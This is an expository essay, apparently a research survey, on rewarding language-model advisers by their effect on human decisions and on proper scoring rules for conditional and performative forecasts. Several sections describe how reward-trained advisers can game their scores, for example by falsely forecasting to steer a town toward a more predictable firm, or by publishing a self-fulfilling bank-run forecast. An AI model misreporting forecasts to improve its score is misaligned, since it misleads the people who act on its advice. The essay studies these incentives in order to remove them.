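In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the user judges whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The adviser writes a few hints about what to look for, such as informal language or neatly balanced phrases, but gives no verdict. The researchers call their training method HD-RL.

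They took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 summarise and rewrite each one to produce an equal number of AI-written posts. Three leading models then wrote hints for 60% of the posts. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions using these hints and were right only 51.3% of the time. They recognised 61.2% of the human-written posts and 41.2% of the AI-written ones.

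The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely a reader is to answer "AI", given a post and its hints. It consists of five small networks that read the internal state of Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on new posts. The researchers estimate that no predictor could exceed 72.9% without information about who the reader is. A version given the posts without the hints correctly predicted only 60.8%, so the simulator had learned how the hints affect people as well as which posts are hard.

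Finally, they trained Qwen 3.6 to write better hints. For each post, Qwen wrote eight sets of hints, and the simulator predicted the probability q that someone who read a given set would choose correctly. The reward for each set was 1 + ln q, with a minimum of −5.

To test the result, the researchers recruited 693 people, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6, chosen at random. The table gives the share of correct decisions, adjusted for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the participants.

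| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices by simulated people (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Same, with a simulator trained on a language model's choices | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints preferred by a language model judge | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The version trained on its own verdicts identified 85.7% of posts correctly, but its hints helped readers little. A language model was also a poor substitute for human readers, since it classified 76.4% of the original posts correctly with hints that left people close to chance. The language model judge usually preferred hints that pointed to a human author, including for 83.6% of the AI-written posts. The trial had no group without hints, so it shows HD-RL's advantage over other training methods but not how much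 the hints helped overall.

HD-RL scores a correct choice as 1 and any wrong one as 0, so it rewards the hit rate of the human's decisions. Suppose a teacher considers a false accusation of using AI nine times as bad as missing a real case, and sets the penalties at 9 and 1. With the error rates in the trial, and half the posts written by AI, following HD-RL's hints would give this teacher an average loss of 1.70 per post, compared with 0.50 for never accusing anyone. A developer could put the teacher's penalties into the reward, but might also need new data on how people decide when they face those penalties.

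The logarithm in the reward can also favour hints that make readers less accurate. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a post has a 70% chance of being AI-written. Accuracy is highest, at 70%, when the hints lead every reader to answer "AI". The log reward treats the share of readers who answer "AI" as a forecast, so it is highest on average when 70% of them do, and only 58% of answers are then correct. However, Shu and colleagues used standard GRPO, and its division by the standard deviation removes most of this effect when the hints in a group have similar effects on readers. They leave a comparison with a plain accuracy reward to future work.

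### Advice for an ideal reader

Another approach is to calculate what the advice would be worth to a perfectly rational reader. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), the reader has a recommendation, such as a vision model's estimate of the chance that a chest X-ray shows heart trouble, and a long text, such as a radiologist's report. A language model picks out findings from the text that the recommendation has missed.

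A statistical model estimates the probability of heart trouble first from the recommendation alone, then from the recommendation and the findings. The reward depends on how much the findings improve the result of the best action. There is no reward for findings that do not appear in the text. An empty list gets full reward if no finding would have helped.

If the river town already has a forecast of 20%, a finding that raises it to 35% is worth nothing, because the town would put up its barriers anyway. A finding that lowers it to 5% saves the town money. The reward can also leave the reader with a distorted belief. Suppose one finding raises the chance of heart trouble to 80%, a second lowers it to 60%, and the doctor acts on anything above 50%. The model earns the same reward whether or not it mentions the second finding.

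Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to test the method with 232 people who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the ratings of one demographic group and predicted the majority view of a wider population. They were right 49.8% of the time without further help and 60.9% of the time with ComplLLM's findings. When people instead saw the direct predictions of another trained model, accuracy was 48.2%, even though an ideal reader would have gained the most from those predictions. In this task at least, informative predictions helped people only when they came in a form people could check for themselves.

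Adding ComplLLM's findings to a paper and its reviews also helped another language model predict whether a conference would accept the paper. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.9%. The findings came from the same reviews, so they helped the model use information it already had.

### When the stakes change the forecast

Some advisers also recommend an action, so they must estimate a probability and then weigh it against what the user stands to lose. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested these two steps separately in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. One case describes a student who has passed none of nine courses. They first asked each model for the probability that the student would drop out, without mentioning any decision, and took the average of five answers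 as the model's belief.

In a fresh conversation, they presented the same case with a pair of costs and asked for a probability and an action. For example, if unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropout is above 9%. They used five pairs of costs, which put the threshold at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. They also framed the choice in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or trading a contract.

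The costs don't affect whether the student will drop out, but they changed the models' answers. The researchers tested six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without written reasoning, adding the costs shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers. Between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

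The remedy was to train the model on examples that paired its original belief with the action that followed from the costs. This reduced the shift in beliefs to between 2 and 12 points, and much of the improvement carried over to new subjects. Errors in choosing an action also fell, but remained between 16% and 43% for unfamiliar types of framing. Training the models to write out the calculation brought errors below 2% on familiar framings for three of the larger models. On unfamiliar types, three of the six models then did worse than their untrained versions had with reasoning.

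The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some cases with irrelevant details. Before training, models that answered without reasoning identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in at least 85%. For five of the six models, the best system used one trained version to check whether both costs were given and another to make the decision. It handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly.

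This training makes advice consistent with the model's beliefs, but it does not make those beliefs accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered larger models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but all of them were overconfident, so they often took jobs they should have declined.

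A reward based only on the final action does not distinguish a bad probability from a bad use of the costs. A model can exaggerate a 35% risk to 60%, wrongly apply a threshold of 50%, and still choose the right action because the two errors cancel out. Scoring the probability separately would expose the exaggeration.

### Options nobody tries

A user comparing several options needs a forecast for each but sees the result of only the one they choose. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) illustrate this problem in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Using their numbers, suppose the river town must hire one of two firms to finish a flood wall before the rainy season. Firm A has a 50% chance of finishing in time and firm B has a 25% chance. The town hires the firm with the higher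 forecast and pays the adviser according to that forecast's Brier score.

An honest adviser gives firm A a 50% chance of finishing the wall in time and firm B a 25% chance. The town hires firm A, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser instead says 20% for firm A and 25% for firm B, the town hires firm B, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. This lower score is better, because firm B's result is easier to predict, but the lie has halved the town's chance of getting its wall in time. Checking the adviser's calibration would not reveal the lie, because the forecast for firm B was honest and the forecast for firm A was never tested.

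Markets can create the same incentive. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, depending on which has the higher chance of making a profit according to a market. The market's current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the correction.

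Training on past events removes this incentive, because the model's forecasts can't change what people chose. But the reasons for people's choices can also affect the outcomes. Alexander gives the example of voters who elect Democrats because the economy is already bad. A weak economy after the election would then be poor evidence about the effect of electing them. Similarly, if towns have mostly hired firm A for easy walls, its record will overstate its chances on a hard one. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game. In the game, unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

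### What honest advice about options costs

Researchers have proposed several rewards that remove the adviser's incentive to steer the town towards firm B. The table shows the adviser's expected reward in the flood wall example.

| Reward | Says 50% and 25% | Says 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score for the firm hired | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Same, with some random hiring and reweighting | −0.44 | −0.53 |
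| 1 if the wall is finished, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Profit on shares sold at every price | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Result plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier score) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Negative squared gap between forecast and true chance | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the adviser has a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the user has some chance of choosing each one. The town could hire the firm with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other firm 5% of the time, then divide the adviser's score by the probability it gave to the firm it hired. Both forecasts then count equally on average. With honest advice, the random hiring lowers the town's chance of getting its wall by 1.25 percentage points. It also makes the reward noisier, because the score is multiplied by 20 whenever the town hires the less promising firm. The method would be hard to use in medicine, because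 few patients would let a surgeon choose their operation partly at random.

A simpler solution is to give the adviser a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe this as owning shares in the user's project. If each share pays 1 when the wall is finished, the adviser wants the town to hire the better firm. Giving away a fixed number of shares doesn't reward an accurate probability, but selling them at a range of prices does. Suppose the town offers shares at every price from 0 to 1, and an adviser who states probability q must buy all those priced below q. If y is 1 when the wall is finished and 0 otherwise, the adviser's profit is

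qy − q²/2.

This reward equals half of RLCR's, with a finished wall counted as a correct answer. Both rewards must make an adviser choose the option most likely to succeed and state its probability honestly.

The method is more limited when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a reward never favours a bad recommendation, the expected value of the recommended option is the only thing it can give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal. Suppose a half-finished wall is worth 0.5 to the town. An adviser would earn the same for predicting that the wall will certainly be half finished as for predicting an even chance of a complete wall or none, although the town might want to plan differently for each. Rewarding the extra detail would give the adviser a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict.

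If the user knows that the options differ clearly in value, a small proper score can supply the missing detail. Boeken and colleagues add this score to the user's result and give it a weight smaller than the smallest possible difference in expected value between two options. In the table, the weight is 0.2 and the difference is 0.25. The method can fail if the difference is smaller than expected. With the same weight, a gamble with an even chance of 1 or 0 has an expected value of 0.50 and earns the adviser 0.65. A completely predictable option worth 0.49 earns 0.69, so the adviser would recommend the slightly worse option.

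Boeken and colleagues also suggest removing the advantage of predictable options by scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The user doesn't know the true chance, but can get an unbiased estimate of the squared gap from at least two results for each option tried. The adviser then neither gains nor loses by steering the town to firm B, because the false forecast for firm A still goes untested.

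An adviser might also have reasons unrelated to its score to prefer one option, such as owning part of firm B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with such interests. Chen and colleagues describe the approach as compensating the expert for what it loses when honest advice leads to a choice it dislikes. The approach assumes that the choice does not affect the event being predicted, so it does not apply to the flood wall example.

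### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about the flood wall affect which firm gets the job, but some forecasts change the probability of the event they describe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the true probability becomes

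p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is honest if it is still correct after publication, as forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are here. Publishing 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. Publishing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected score of 0.054, the best available. A forecaster trained to get the best score would therefore announce that a run was certain and very probably cause one, although it could have honestly published 10%.

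Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. Suppose that raising the forecast by one point changes the true probability by a constant α points, where α is below 0.5. Setting the rate of change of the expected Brier score to zero shows that the best report p differs from the resulting probability by

α(p − 0.5),

unless the best report is 0% or 100%. If α is 0.2 and the best report is 90%, the true probability is 82%. Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves thus reward overconfidence. When a warning prompts people to prevent the event, α is negative and the best report is closer to 50% than the truth, so the forecaster hedges.

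Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness for some kinds of influence, and that under fairly general conditions an honest forecast almost never scores best. For yes-or-no events, a score can be designed to make the error as small as the developer likes, but only by weighting mistakes very unevenly. With an exponential score, keeping the error to one percentage point when α is 0.2 means weighting mistakes near 90% almost nine million times as heavily as mistakes near 10%. Training a model with that score would do little to make its low probabilities accurate. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

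The developer can instead score each new forecast against outcomes that an earlier forecast produced, so the model gains nothing by influencing outcomes. If repeating this process settles on a forecast, that forecast is honest. In the bank example, training that starts at 50% ends at 10%, while training that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but what happens to the bank depends on where training started.

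Training on past events also removes the reward for influence, because new forecasts can't change old outcomes. That reward would return if a developer scored each forecast by its simulated effect on depositors, as HD-RL scores hints by their effect on readers.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists because the forecast changes the outcome. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to no outbreak, and any other forecast leads to an outbreak, so every forecast is wrong. The solution is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action. Here, the chance of an outbreak is 0% with distancing and 100% without it, which is correct whatever the officials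 decide. This works whenever the forecast affects the event only through the action.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to influence events, because false forecasts can change which action the officials take. A developer who uses conditional forecasts therefore faces the problem of the two firms again and still needs one of the remedies for it. Boeken and colleagues mention another option, from Hudson, of having several forecasters compete in a game where one's gain is another's loss.
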